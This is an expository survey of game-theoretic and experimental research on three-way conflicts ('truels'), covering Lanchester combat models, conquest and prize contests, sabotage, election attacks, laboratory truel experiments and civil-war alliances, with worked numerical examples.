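a² > (θ_BA/θ_AB)b² + (θ_CA/θ_AC)c² + 2(θ_BA/θ_AC)bc,

where θ_BA is B's kill rate against A, and so on. Here C stands for the opponent that A should destroy first, which may not be the weakest. To find it, A multiplies each opponent's kill rate against A by A's kill rate against that opponent and picks the larger product. A concentrates all its fire on that opponent before turning to the other.

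If one side is dominant, it wins. Otherwise, Kress and colleagues prove, every Nash equilibrium ends with the annihilation of all sides.

For example, suppose A, B and C have 49, 47 and 4 units and equal kill rates. A aims 46 units of fire at B and 3 at C, B aims 46 at A and 1 at C, and C aims 3 at A and 1 at B. Each side then receives as much fire as it has units, so all three shrink at the same percentage rate. C keeps its 4% share of the total, which shrinks towards zero. This balance is impossible if A has more units than B and C combined, because they can't direct enough fire at A.

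The players don't have to find that exact balance. If A comes close to being dominant, B and C can stop it by directing all their fire at A. No player can force a win against opponents who respond this way, though the course of the fighting before annihilation may vary. Small mistakes, reinforcements or chance events don't change the result unless they make one side dominant.

A truce between A and B is risky in this model. Suppose the three sides have 40, 35 and 25 units, A and B both attack C, and C fires only at A. When C is down to 0.7 units, A has 35.7 and B has 35, so A is exactly as strong as the other two combined. If B doesn't turn on A at that moment, A becomes dominant and wins. Kress and colleagues expect real combatants to stay well away from such boundaries, since a small error there could decide who wins the war.

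The same result holds in a version of the model in which a side has constant firepower for as long as it survives, however small it becomes. With equal kill rates, A is then dominant only if

a > b + 2c.

A does best to eliminate C first, but it takes fire from both B and C while doing so. C counts double because it does as much damage as B while both are alive. If B has 45 units and C has 5, A would need more than 55.

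### The goals behind mutual destruction

The annihilation result depends on what the players want. In this model, each tries to maximize its own surviving force minus the surviving forces of its opponents. A side that can't win would therefore rather everyone be destroyed, and it uses its last units to stop its rivals from winning. Kress and colleagues get the same outcome from any goal that rises with a player's own survivors and falls with its opponents'. In the usual truel, by contrast, a player that is about to lose gains nothing by preventing a rival's victory.

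They recover an advantage for the weakest player by giving each player a more short-sighted goal, which is to slow the growth of its own losses as much as possible at each moment. Suppose each player has the same kill rate against both opponents, with A's the highest and C's the lowest. When A destroys a unit of B, the fire hitting A falls by B's kill rate times the fraction of B's fire aimed at A. So if both opponents aim only at A, A should shoot at B, whose units do more damage than C's. B should shoot at A for the same reason. A and B end up fighting each other. Nobody attacks C, so it is indifferent between them.

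If the players adjust their fire gradually, this pattern is stable. In another stable pattern, A and C fight each other and B divides its fire, but the players reach it from fewer starting points. If B's and C's kill rates add up to more than A's, there is also a small set of stable arrangements in which B and C fight each other and A divides its fire between them.

MacKay (2018), in *When Lanchester met Richardson*, sums up the difference as one between seeking long-term victory and seeking a short-term reduction in losses.

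"Weakest" here refers to the effectiveness of each unit, not the size of the army. C is safe because each of its units is less dangerous than each of B's. A's short-sightedness would not protect C if C had a small army with weapons as good as B's. If B and C were both firing only at A, A would then reduce its losses just as fast by shooting at C as by shooting at B.

Even if A and B ignore C, C still has to win the war. If C stays out of the fighting, it must be stronger than what remains of the winner. If C joins in, A and B must keep ignoring it.

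### When the sides can't redirect their fire

Geography, hatred or existing commitments may prevent combatants from changing targets. *Lanchester Model for Three-Way Combat* (Kress, Caulkins and colleagues, 2017) models a war in which each side divides its fire between its two opponents in fixed proportions until one of the three is gone, and the remaining two then fight under the square law. Because no side can redirect its fire at one that is pulling ahead, the war nearly always has a winner.

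In one example, all units are equally effective and two bitter enemies aim 90% of their fire at each other. The third side chooses how to divide its own fire before the war. If it is large enough, it wins however it aims. If it is somewhat weaker, it can win only by concentrating on the stronger enemy. In other cases it is a kingmaker, unable to win but able to decide which enemy does. If one of the two enemies aims mainly at the third side instead, the third side wins from fewer starting positions but is a kingmaker in more.

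A very small army needs its enemies to ignore it almost completely to survive. Suppose armies A, B and C have 49, 47 and 4 units. If A and B each aim 10% of their fire at C, they destroy it while they still have about three fifths of their combined strength.

Unaimed fire removes the third party's advantage if everyone fights everyone. In *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare*, Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi (2021) prove that if each army divides its unaimed fire evenly among the others, the only survivor is the army that starts with the most total firepower. Each army faces the fire of all the others but not its own, so at each moment the strongest loses the smallest percentage of its troops and the weakest loses the largest.

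A small army can still survive as an ally. Suppose B has 45 units and C has 5, and both attack A, which has 50 and splits its unaimed fire equally between them. The two sides are equal in number, but A loses because its fire is divided. B and C each keep half their troops, leaving C with 2.5 units. Cangiotti and colleagues note that in a model with discrete time steps instead of continuous fighting, a very small ally might disappear even when its side wins.

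A weak army can also survive because its only enemy is losing to other armies. In one four-sided simulation, a strong army fought three opponents. Two of them also fought each other, while the third, a weaker army, fought only the strong one. The strong army would have beaten the weaker army but not the other two, so it perished and the weaker army survived.

### When the winner takes the loser's strength

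Capture has the opposite effect to attrition. In a random-order truel where A, B and C have 50%, 40% and 10% of the total marksmanship, which here stands for strength in general, C normally wins 18.3% of the time. If whoever eliminates an opponent absorbs its strength, C's chance of winning falls to 15.0%.

It still makes sense for everyone to aim at the strongest opponent, since that is also the most valuable one to absorb. C can win in three ways:

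- A hits B first (50%) and grows to 90%. C wins the final duel 10% of the time, which contributes 5 percentage points.
- B hits A first (40%) and also grows to 90%. This contributes 4 points.
- C hits A first (10%) and grows to 60%. It then beats B 60% of the time, which contributes 6 points.

In general, with S = a+b+c, C's chance of winning is

c/S × (1 + a/S).

B wins exactly its share, as it does without capture, and A wins a(a+b)/S², which is 45% in this example. A very weak C facing two equal rivals wins about 1.5 times its share instead of twice its share.

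C's guaranteed place in the final duel now gives it no advantage by itself. If C held its fire until one of the others was gone, it would face an opponent with all the remaining strength, and its chance of winning would exactly equal its share of the total strength. C's whole advantage comes from the chance of absorbing A early, so a weak player shouldn't wait.

Capture matters more when there are more rivals. The figures below are for a player with 1% of the total strength, when its rivals share the rest equally and everyone attacks the strongest opponent.

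| Equal rivals | Wins without capture | Wins with capture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 3.4% |

When the winner of a fight captures the loser's strength, dividing the rivals' total strength among more players helps the weak player less than it would without capture, because the last remaining rival has usually absorbed the others' strength.

### When losers change sides

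Amengual and Toral study a version in which the players argue instead of shooting. Marksmanship becomes the probability of persuading another player, who then adopts the persuader's opinion and argues for it with the same ability. The contest ends when all three agree. When A, B and C have abilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, A's opinion wins 38.6% of the time, B's 37.8% and C's 23.4%. In the ordinary random-order truel, C won most often and A least often.

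Conversion is harder for C than simple capture. A's converts argue as well as A, but anyone C persuades, even A, argues only as well as C. C also has to win over at least two people, because the group always has three members. The next table compares the versions. The second figure in its last row is calculated from Toral and Amengual's formula for the conversion game.

| Version | C's chance with 1, 0.8, 0.5 | C's chance with 1, 0.8, 0.05 |
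| --- | --- | --- |
| C's share | 21.7% | 2.7% |
| Loser drops out | 36.2% | 5.3% |
| Winner absorbs the loser's strength | 31.2% | 4.2% |
| Loser converts | 23.4% | 0.6% |

A very weak opinion prevails much less often than its share would suggest, because its chance of prevailing is roughly proportional to the square of that share. If the losers of a contest join the winner, rivalry between strong players does not help a very weak one.

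### Whether to wait for the large prize

In these truels a player that shoots and misses loses nothing. An attack that fails in a war of conquest may be fatal. Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017), in *The Strategy of Conquest*, model kingdoms that fight to the finish, with the winner taking the loser's land and resources. A ruler with resources x beats one with resources y with probability

x^γ/(x^γ + y^γ),

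where γ measures how decisive superior resources are. At γ = 1, each side's chance equals its portion of their combined resources, as in a random-order duel. A higher γ favours the richer side, and a lower γ favours the poorer one.

Suppose C has resources of 10 and its rivals have 50 and 40. C can attack them one at a time, in either order, or wait for them to fight and then face the winner, which would have 90.

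| γ | C attacks both in turn | C waits for the winner | A's better first target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 17.0% | 25.0% | B |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | Either |
| 2 | 2.9% | 1.2% | C |

Dziubiński and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If γ is above 1, so that superior resources are decisive, a ruler should attack without waiting and take on opponents in increasing order of resources. The strong therefore have a reason to conquer the weakest player before they fight each other. In the example with γ = 2, A wins 66.6% of the time if it attacks C first and then B, against 60.2% in the opposite order. If γ is below 1, it is better to wait, and to attack the strongest opponent first.

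With γ above 1 and at least three kingdoms, every ruler keeps attacking until one controls everything. Poor rulers attack much richer ones because delay would make the rich harder to beat. If fighting costs nothing, peace is possible only when γ is below 1 and each ruler fears the wars that would follow a victory.

The article *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines three historical systems of three great powers, including China's Three Kingdoms. It finds that when one power collapsed, both survivors had a similarly urgent interest in seizing as much of its territory and resources as they could.

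War can also destroy part of the prize, leaving the winner with only a fraction of the combined resources. If the losses are large enough, no one fights. When losses are intermediate, a small kingdom can sometimes keep the peace between two richer neighbours by acting as a buffer state. Dziubiński and colleagues find that it can do this only if it is poor and lies between them, so here its survival depends on its position as well as its lack of resources.

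## Prize contests with and without aimed attacks

In many contests every player survives, and what matters is who gets a prize, such as a contract or an elected office. Economists describe these contests with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its probability of winning. According to Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, such formulas appear in models of tournaments, lobbying, war and sport. In the ratio form, side i's chance is its own effort divided by everyone's total:

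xᵢ/(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

Hirshleifer points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the result can also represent the share of the prize that a side wins. The paper compares the ratio form with a difference form, in which a side's chance of winning depends on the gap between the efforts and follows a logistic curve. A side that makes no effort while its rival makes some has no chance under the ratio form but keeps some chance under the difference form.

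The ratio form looks like the share benchmark with effort in place of marksmanship. But players choose how much effort to make, and that effort reduces their payoff. Their effort is also unaimed, so any effort A makes to stay ahead of B lowers C's chance of winning as well.

### One strong rival or several

In "The Paradox of Power" (1991), Hirshleifer argued that the poorer side in a conflict often does better than its resources suggest, because it gains more by fighting over a rich rival's output than by producing its own. In the simplest version of his model, two sides pool whatever they produce and divide the pool in proportion to their fighting efforts. A side with 4% of all resources puts everything into fighting, its rival puts in a sixth of its own resources, and the weaker side gets 20% of the pool.

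A second strong rival removes most of this advantage. If two rivals have 48% each, both put about half of their resources into fighting, and the weak side's share of the pool falls to 7.4%. The pool is also smaller because the strong sides produce less, so the weak side ends up with 3.4% of the original resources, less than the 4% it started with. Against a single rival it would have ended up with 16%.

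If effort has a price, extra rivals can make a weak player give up altogether. Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, solve the ratio contest for any number of players. Let X be the total effort, and let kᵢ be what a unit of effort costs player i, as a fraction of the prize. The player adds effort until the extra chance of winning is worth no more than the cost:

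(X − xᵢ)/X² = kᵢ.

Its chance of winning, xᵢ/X, is therefore 1 − kᵢX. The chances of the n active players must add up to 1, so X is n−1 divided by the sum of all their costs, and player i's chance is

1 − (n−1)kᵢ/(k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ).

A player with a cost of 2 per unit of effort wins a third of the time against one rival with a cost of 1. If a second rival with a cost of 1 joins, the formula gives 1 − 2×2/4 = 0, and the weak player drops out. The two strong players' efforts now total 1/2, so a small first effort by the weak player would raise its expected winnings by 2 per unit of effort, which only matches its cost. In a three-player contest, the weakest player stays in only if its cost is lower than the other two costs combined.

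Even a slight disadvantage eliminates a player if it has enough rivals. The next table is for a player whose effort costs 1.2 per unit, 20% more than each rival's cost of 1. The player's share is the portion of total effort it would make if everyone spent the same amount.

| Strong rivals | Weak player's share | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 2 | 29.4% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 21.7% | 14.3% |
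| 5 | 14.3% | 3.2% |
| 6 | 12.2% | 0% |

In the n-player truel, a weak player's chance of winning stayed the same as strong players joined, even though its share fell. Here its chance falls faster than its share. The prize is also worth less than these chances suggest, since a player that wins a third of the time keeps only a ninth of the prize after paying for its effort. (The payoff formula that Díaz-García and colleagues give leaves out this cost.)

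Dropping out makes sense only for a player that has a better use for its resources. If each player has a fixed stock of effort with no other use, every player spends its whole stock and wins in proportion to that stock.

Two contestants can also drive out a third without aiming at it, if they work for the same coordinator. Díaz-García and colleagues study a coordinator who can't dictate its subordinates' efforts but can tell each of them what the prize is worth. Suppose the subordinates have costs of 1 and 4. Left to themselves, they would drive out only a rival with a cost of at least 5. If the coordinator overstates the prize to the subordinate with the higher cost and understates it to the other, they can drive out a rival with a cost of 4.

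### Sabotaging a chosen rival

Sabotage is effort that lowers a particular rival's chances. In the ratio form, removing a rival's contribution raises every remaining player's chance by the same percentage, so a player gains most by sabotaging its strongest opponent.

Suppose A, B and C contribute 49, 47 and 4 units, and sabotage wipes out one player's contribution. If A sabotages B, A's chance of winning rises from 49% to 92.5%. Sabotaging C would raise it only to 51%. B has just as strong a reason to sabotage A. C would gain less than 4 percentage points from sabotaging either of them, so sabotage will often not be worthwhile for C. But if A sabotages B, C's chance rises from 4% to 7.5% without C doing anything.

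Kai Konrad analysed this side effect in a 2000 model of lobbying. Self-promotion hurts all of a player's rivals, whereas sabotage hurts one and helps the rest. Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, summarise the model as predicting less sabotage when there are more contestants. Among three equal players, eliminating one rival's contribution raises the saboteur's chance of winning from 33% to 50%. Among ten, it raises it from 10% to 11%, and the eight bystanders get most of the benefit. A weak player therefore gains most from sabotage when it has only two strong rivals.

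That gain may not last. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) shows that, among contestants of equal strength, sabotaging a rival becomes more valuable with each rival already sabotaged. If sabotaging the last rival is worthwhile, so is sabotaging all of them. In the example, sabotaging C likewise gains A only 2 percentage points while B is still competing, but 7.5 points once B's contribution is gone.

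In a 2003 model of promotion tournaments, Kong-Pin Chen found that more able contestants attract more sabotage. This helps weaker colleagues relative to the favourite, but it doesn't necessarily make the weakest one the most likely to win. In the example, C would still have only a 7.5% chance of winning after A had sabotaged B. C would become the favourite only if A and B sabotaged each other at the same time, much as in a simultaneous truel.

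### Fighting on several fronts

Strong players can also help a weak one by using up each other's capacity. In Franke and Öztürk's 2015 model, contestants are linked in a network, and each fights a separate two-sided contest with every neighbour. Additional effort becomes more burdensome as a contestant's total effort across all its battles increases. *How strength asymmetries shape multi-sided conflicts* (Cortes-Corrales and Gorny, 2024) uses a version of this model to study what happens when a government or international organisation strengthens or weakens one party to a war.

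Suppose A and B are equally strong and C's effort is only a twentieth as effective as theirs. Each pair fights over a prize of the same size, the ratio form decides each battle, and each contestant's cost is proportional to the square of their total effort. Solving the model for this case and two variations gives the following chances.

| Situation | C's chance in each of its battles |
| --- | --- |
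| C has one strong rival | 4.8% |
| C has two strong rivals, who choose their effort in each battle | 7.2% |
| C has two strong rivals, who must make the same effort in every battle | 1.8% |

A second strong rival helps C if the strong players can aim their effort and hurts C if they can't.

This is because effort matters most in close battles. In equilibrium, a contestant's effort in a battle is proportional to p(1−p), where p is its chance of winning that battle. For A this is 0.25 against B but only about 0.07 against C, so A directs 79% of its effort at B and the rest at C. If A has to make the same effort in every battle, its rivalry with B makes it fight harder against C too.

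Sun, Xu and Zhou (2023), in *Effort Discrimination and Curvature of Contest Technology in Conflict Networks*, compare these two ways of fighting more generally. They find that, with the ratio form, total effort and payoffs are the same under both for a class of networks they call semi-symmetric. The same holds for the triangle above if all three players are equally strong, but the ability to aim matters once C is weaker than the others.

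In the model, weakening one party also intensifies the fight between the other two. If C starts out as strong as A and B and then loses 95% of its effectiveness, it loses most of its battles, and A and B each put about a quarter more effort into fighting each other.

### When strength changes over time

Unlike these network and sabotage models, Dubovik and Parakhonyak's *Selective Competition* (2009) lets contestants grow or shrink from one period to the next. In each period, each of three players divides its resources between its two rivals, and the results affect how powerful everyone is later. A revised version, *Drugs, guns, and targeted competition* (2014), applies the model to drug wars.

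The result depends on how much the players value future payoffs. If they value them highly enough, each concentrates on its stronger opponent. The strongest player loses power and the weaker ones gain it, until all three are equally powerful and remain in the contest. A player that started with 4% of the total power would end up with a third. If the players care only about immediate payoffs, the weaker two eventually lose to the strongest.

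This is nearly the opposite of what Kress and colleagues found for armies, where short-sightedness protected the side with the least dangerous units. The players' goals probably explain the difference. Those armies wanted to limit their own losses, whereas a short-sighted player seeking quick gains has no particular reason to hold back a rival who will be dangerous later.

### Attacks in election campaigns

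Three-candidate elections can test these ideas because campaigns combine unaimed effort (promoting oneself) with aimed effort (attacking an opponent). In the model in *Modeling Negative Campaigning* (Skaperdas and Grofman, 1995), no candidate attacks the weaker of its two opponents. Any attacks therefore target the front-runner or, if the front-runner makes them, the candidate in second place. Nobody attacks the candidate in third. If the third candidate is far behind, it doesn't attack anyone either and only promotes itself. But such a candidate is mainly a spoiler, so any extra votes are unlikely to win it the election.

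*Electoral Campaign Attacks* (Nakaguma and Souza, 2022) adds a gain for the candidate who stays out of the fight. In its model, an attack takes away a fraction of the target's support and divides it equally between the other two candidates. Suppose three candidates have 45%, 40% and 15% of the vote, and an attack removes a tenth of its target's support. If the top two attack each other, they fall to 42.5% and 38.25%, and the third candidate rises to 19.25% without attacking anyone. The third candidate's support has grown by more than a quarter but is still well below that of the other two.

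When attacks have small effects, the model predicts that all three candidates prefer to attack their highest-ranked opponent and that the runner-up has the strongest incentive to attack. It also predicts that the top two will attack each other less if the third candidate is stronger, because their attacks would shift votes to a more serious rival. A weak party's growth can therefore reduce the fighting that benefits it.

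Nakaguma and Souza tested these predictions on 10,461 Brazilian mayoral races from 2012 and 2016. Candidates who are slandered or falsely accused can sue for a right of reply at the offender's expense, and the judge has to decide within 72 hours. They used these lawsuits as a record of who had attacked whom. The following figures are for races decided in a single round in which exactly three candidates got more than 15% of the vote.

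| Attacker and target | How often such an attack occurred |
| --- | --- |
| Second attacks first | 5.2% |
| First attacks second | 4.5% |
| Third attacks first | 3.1% |

The other three combinations, including both kinds of attack on the third candidate, were rarer. The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but the third candidate attacked the winner significantly less often than the runner-up did. In a broader sample, a vote share 10 percentage points higher for the third candidate was associated with 2.3 percentage points fewer attacks by the runner-up on the winner.

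These patterns fit the theory, though other differences between candidates might explain some of them. Nakaguma and Souza therefore also compared candidates who had narrowly come second with those who had narrowly come third. The two groups were otherwise similar, but earlier research had found that being labelled runner-up helps a candidate at the next election. Just over 1% of the narrow third-place candidates faced an attack next time, and the rate for narrow runners-up was about 2 percentage points higher. This could be partly because runners-up were more likely to run again. Nakaguma and Souza estimate that the effect among candidates who did run again was probably at least 3.7 points, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

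Counting lawsuits may also underestimate attacks on weak candidates, because someone with little hope of winning may not bother to sue. The 15% threshold excludes very minor candidates as well.

Electoral rules affect who attacks whom. Brazilian cities with more than 200,000 registered voters hold a runoff between the top two candidates if nobody wins a majority in the first round. This makes second place worth having, so the candidates in second and third place compete directly for it. In the model, the third candidate becomes the most aggressive, and the second and third may prefer to attack each other instead of the front-runner. Nakaguma and Souza compared cities just above and just below the threshold and found that, under the runoff system, third candidates were significantly more aggressive and attacks between the second and third were considerably more common. A weak contestant is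 less likely to be left alone if it threatens to take the last available place.

Nakaguma and Souza cite several laboratory experiments and two studies of professional sport, published in 2012 and 2013, which found that more able contestants suffer more sabotage outside politics too.

### Whether the bystander gains votes

Galasso and colleagues ran a field experiment to test how one candidate's attack on another affects a third. They studied the 2015 mayoral election in Cava de' Tirreni, an Italian town of about 55,000 people, where an incumbent faced two main challengers. One challenger let the researchers randomize his door-to-door campaign across the town's 55 electoral precincts. Volunteers delivered a positive message about him in 18 precincts and a negative message about the incumbent in another 18, and did not visit the remaining 19.

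The other challenger did 3.7 percentage points better in the precincts that got the negative message than in those that got the positive one. Adjusting for differences between the precincts lowers the estimate to 2.7 points but makes it more precise. The attack had no statistically significant effect on the incumbent's or the attacker's vote, although with so few precincts the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

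An uninvolved candidate can gain from an attack, but in this case the one who gained was the strongest of the three, and the attacker was the weakest. That candidate averaged 29.4% of the vote in the precincts that the volunteers visited, compared with 24.5% for the incumbent and 14.7% for the attacker. Some voters may have turned against the incumbent and then chosen the challenger with the better chance of winning, which would favor strong bystanders over weak ones.

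To rule out such tactical voting, the researchers invented an election and told about 1,500 survey respondents that all three candidates had similar chances. Respondents watched a video from each candidate. When one challenger attacked the incumbent in a neutral tone instead of presenting his own plans, support for the other challenger rose from 35.9% to 53%. The attacker's support fell from 29.4% to 17%, while the incumbent's didn't change significantly.

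The bystander gained here mainly because respondents punished the attacker. In a version with only two candidates, the attacker's support fell from 54% to 46%, so the attack helped its target. But in a truel, C's gain doesn't depend on anyone holding the shooting against A.

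## Whom people, armed groups and language models attack

The weakest player benefits from its rivals' strength only if they keep attacking each other. In laboratory truels, people playing the stronger roles usually attack each other first but often turn on the weakest player after the first exchange. Armed groups follow this pattern less closely, and there is little evidence about language models.

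### Laboratory truels

Cole (1970), in *Uelative Conflict*, divided 24 male students into eight groups of three, who played for three hours a day over 14 days. Each player started a game with 20 points. In each round, each player attacked one opponent, all at the same time, and each attack removed a fixed number of points set by the attacker's strength. A player with no points left was out. A sole survivor scored 100, and after every six hours of play the student with the highest score in each group received double pay.

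The groups played 624 games of each type. The table shows how often each player attacked its stronger opponent in each of the first two rounds.

| Points removed per attack by A, B, C | A attacks B | B attacks A | C attacks A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7, 6, 5 | 83%, then 46% | 78%, then 45% | 76%, then 55% |
| 8, 6, 4 | 86%, then 47% | 88%, then 54% | 81%, then 63% |
| 9, 6, 3 | 89%, then 51% | 93%, then 60% | 90%, then 77% |
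| 10, 6, 2 | 96%, then 91% | 98%, then 96% | 97%, then 98% |
| 11, 6, 1 | 97%, then 93% | 85%, then 83% | 79%, then 82% |

In the opening round, people usually attacked their strongest opponent, and did so more consistently when the differences in strength were larger. The exception was the 11, 6, 1 game, in which B and C could not win if A wanted to win, and sometimes attacked each other just to end the game sooner.

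By the second round, A and B had usually lost about half their points and C had usually lost none. In the first three games, A and B then attacked C about as often as they attacked each other. They left C alone only when its attacks were nearly harmless.

Cole compared this behaviour with a model in which players divide their attacks in proportion to the threat each opponent poses. In this game, an opponent's threat is proportional to D²R, where D is the number of points it removes per attack and R is the number it has left. C becomes more threatening relative to the others as they lose points. Players in the model can also think ahead about who will attack them, and each extra step of reasoning squares the ratio between the two threats. The model fitted the opening round fairly well but underestimated how quickly players would turn on C. In the second round of the 9, 6, 3 game, it predicted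 that A would attack B 71% of the time, but A did so 51% of the time.

### Whether the weakest survived

If everyone had always attacked the stronger opponent, C would have won every game of the first three types, which is very different from what happened. In the 9, 6, 3 game, for example, A and B would each have lost nine points a round and dropped out together in the third round, leaving C untouched.

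| Points removed per attack | C's share | Winner if everyone always attacked the stronger opponent | A won | B won | C won | Nobody survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7, 6, 5 | 28% | C | 15% | 19% | 23% | 43% |
| 8, 6, 4 | 22% | C | 17% | 19% | 26% | 37% |
| 9, 6, 3 | 17% | C | 13% | 7% | 11% | 69% |
| 10, 6, 2 | 11% | Nobody | 9% | 1% | 5% | 84% |
| 11, 6, 1 | 6% | A | 95% | 1% | 3% | 1% |

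C won more often than either opponent in the first two games, but it beat its share only in the 8, 6, 4 game. Because the players attacked simultaneously, the most common result in four of the five games was no survivors. When there was a winner, it was C 41%, 42%, 36%, 33% and 3% of the time in the five games respectively, beating its share in all but the last.

A and B had good reason to change targets. After two rounds of attacking each other in the 9, 6, 3 game, they would have had two points each and C would have had 20. Attacking C earlier gave one of them a chance of winning. In a truel with fixed marksmanship, they would get no such warning that C was about to win.

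The bonus may also have encouraged mutual destruction. It depended on having more points than the other two students, so a student who could not win a game was better off if nobody won it. Cole suggests that players sometimes chose their last targets for this reason, although the data couldn't confirm it. The same preference led to annihilation in Kress and colleagues' model of war.

These figures come from only eight groups, who played hundreds of games each, so they are less certain than one would expect from the number of games. Cole's earlier truel, published in 1969, supported the theory less strongly. Players again attacked their stronger opponents more often, but the weakest player had no survival advantage.

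In *Conflict and Survival in Triads*, Hartman, Phillips and Cole (1976) concluded from a similar game that the best way to survive is to be at least as strong as all potential enemies combined. Cole's results show that this depends on how one measures strength. In the 10, 6, 2 game, A's attacks did more damage than B's and C's combined, but A won only 9% of the time because it could absorb no more damage than either of them. With one more point of damage per attack, A won 95% of the time.

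### When the weakest player is easy to eliminate

Cole's C did little damage but was as hard to eliminate as anyone else. In *Development and Test of a Model of Conflict in a Truel*, Hartman (1970) studied a C that was fragile but did as much damage as the others. Every attack removed one point, and the players differed only in how many points they started with. The experiment used 40 groups of three male students, who played six games each. Partitions hid the students from one another, and their labels changed between games so that nobody could carry over a grudge. One game, chosen at random afterwards, decided who received $3 and who received 75 cents.

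Hartman sorted the attacks by whether the distribution of points at the time resembled two strong players facing a weak one or one strong player facing two weak ones.

| Attack | Two strong, one weak | One strong, two weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest attacks second strongest | 69% | 42% |
| Second strongest attacks strongest | 88% | 91% |
| Weakest attacks strongest | 83% | 81% |

The two weaker players behaved much as the theory predicts. The strongest player often didn't, and when it had no close rival, it attacked the weakest player more often than it attacked the second strongest. Hartman explains this as an attempt to reduce the threat. Each opponent takes one point per round, so the strongest player can halve the attacks against it fastest by eliminating the opponent with fewer points. In Kress and colleagues' model where a side keeps its full firepower until it is destroyed,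 the dominant player has the same reason to attack the weakest first.

The strongest player can lose by attacking the weakest first. Suppose A, B and C have 22, 9 and 8 points, A attacks C in every round, and B and C each attack whichever opponent has more points. A eliminates C in the eighth round but has 7 points left to B's 8, and B wins.

Students seem to have learned some of this with practice. When one player was much stronger than the others, that player attacked the second strongest 22% of the time in the first game and 49% in the sixth.

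Even occasional attacks can cancel a small player's advantage. Suppose players A, B and C start with 18, 17 and 4 points, so that C has about a tenth of the total. If everyone always attacks the stronger opponent, C loses nothing, and after nine rounds all three have 4 points. At the average rates for two strong players and a weak one, A and B still mostly attack each other, but A attacks C 31% of the time and B attacks C 12% of the time. Over nine rounds, C can then expect to lose 3.9 of its 4 points.

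Hartman did not report how often each player survived. The experiment therefore shows whom people attack when the weakest player is fragile, but the effect on that player's chance of survival has to be calculated, as it is here.

### Truces between equals

Truels between equally strong players are useful for studying whether people can keep a truce, because no player has a strongest opponent to attack. In *An experimental simulation of an internation truel* (Willis and Long, 1967), 72 people played in 24 groups of three. In each of up to 50 rounds, a player could attack either opponent or neither. Every attack eliminated its target, but the target could make one more decision before leaving and so could retaliate.

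In six of the 24 groups, nobody attacked. In the other 18, the first attack always led to at least one more within the next two rounds, and usually nobody survived. No group ended with two survivors. Almost half of the first attacks came in the second round, and 90% came in the first five, so groups that got through those rounds without an attack usually stayed peaceful.

Aggressive players never survived. Players who avoided aggression survived half the time when everyone knew who had made each attack and how many rounds there would be, but never when they knew neither. Retaliation, which protects all three players in Bossert and colleagues' simultaneous truel, seems to have worked in some groups, but it works poorly if victims can't tell who attacked them. Survival with a known number of rounds is harder to reconcile with game theory, since Brams and Kilgour found that players who know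 the number of rounds should shoot from the start.

Cole tested truces between unequal players by adding an option to pass. If everyone still in the game passed three times in a row, the game ended and the survivors divided the 100 points in proportion to the points they had left. Players passed on only 17% of their opportunities when they were equally strong, on about 10% when their strengths were 7, 6 and 5 or 8, 6 and 4, and almost never when their strengths were 10, 6 and 2.

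### Alliances that need trust

The students were much more willing to cooperate when the rules enforced their agreements. In another part of Cole's experiment, two players could ally against the third before the fighting began. Under one set of rules, allies could never attack each other, and they divided the prize once the third player was gone. Under another, the alliance ended when the third player was gone, and either ally could then attack the other.

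The table below combines results from the 7-6-5, 8-6-4 and 9-6-3 games, with 180 games under each set of rules. It counts the alliances that players formed at the first opportunity.

| Rules | A with B | A with C | B with C | No immediate alliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allies can never attack each other | 77 | 54 | 31 | 18 |
| Alliance ends when the third player is out | 10 | 11 | 19 | 140 |

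When the rules guaranteed that allies would stay at peace, players allied immediately in 90% of games, most often in an alliance between the two strongest. When players had to trust each other, they allied immediately in only 22% of games, and the two weakest were the most likely pair. Enforcing alliances made the weakest player's worst outcome, an alliance between its two rivals, almost eight times as common. This agrees with the theory that A and B would cooperate against C if they could bind themselves. But only two groups played under each set of rules, so a few unusual students could have had a large effect.

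Which alliances formed also depended on how allies divided the prize. When allies split it in proportion to the damage their attacks could do, B and C formed 147 of the 153 immediate alliances, as Gamson's theory predicts. When allies split it equally, the theory predicts no particular pair, but B and C still formed about half of the alliances. Cole suggests that players felt closer to opponents of similar strength.

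In an experiment by Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015), allies who had defeated a common enemy could share the prize peacefully or fight over it. They were more likely to fight if peaceful sharing would have given them unequal amounts. Expecting this fight also made the alliance less effective against the enemy. Non-binding promises not to attack each other did not make peace more likely.

The result is fairly encouraging for a weak third party facing two strong rivals, A and B. Even if A and B agree to attack it, each may hold back effort for their later fight with each other. They should hold back most when they are unequal and the weaker of the two expects a poor settlement.

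### Allies and targets in civil wars

Fotini Christia argues in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012) that armed groups want to be on the winning side but don't want to share the victory with more partners than necessary. She argues that they therefore change sides as the balance of power shifts, and their leaders then find ethnic or religious reasons for the new alliance. Her main cases are Afghanistan and Bosnia.

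The Afghan commander Abdul Rashid Dostum fought for the government in Kabul after 1992, then joined its enemy Gulbuddin Hekmatyar in 1994. In 1996, after the Taliban had taken Kabul and become the strongest force in the country, Dostum allied with the ousted government again. This last change fits the strategy of opposing the strongest opponent. It also shows that an enemy's relative strength can matter more to two groups than their years of fighting each other.

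States have behaved similarly in some periods. Motin (2024) found that in the three historical systems of three great powers mentioned earlier, the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. The exception was when one power was collapsing and the others scrambled to seize what it had left, so a weak but stable power was safer than one in collapse.

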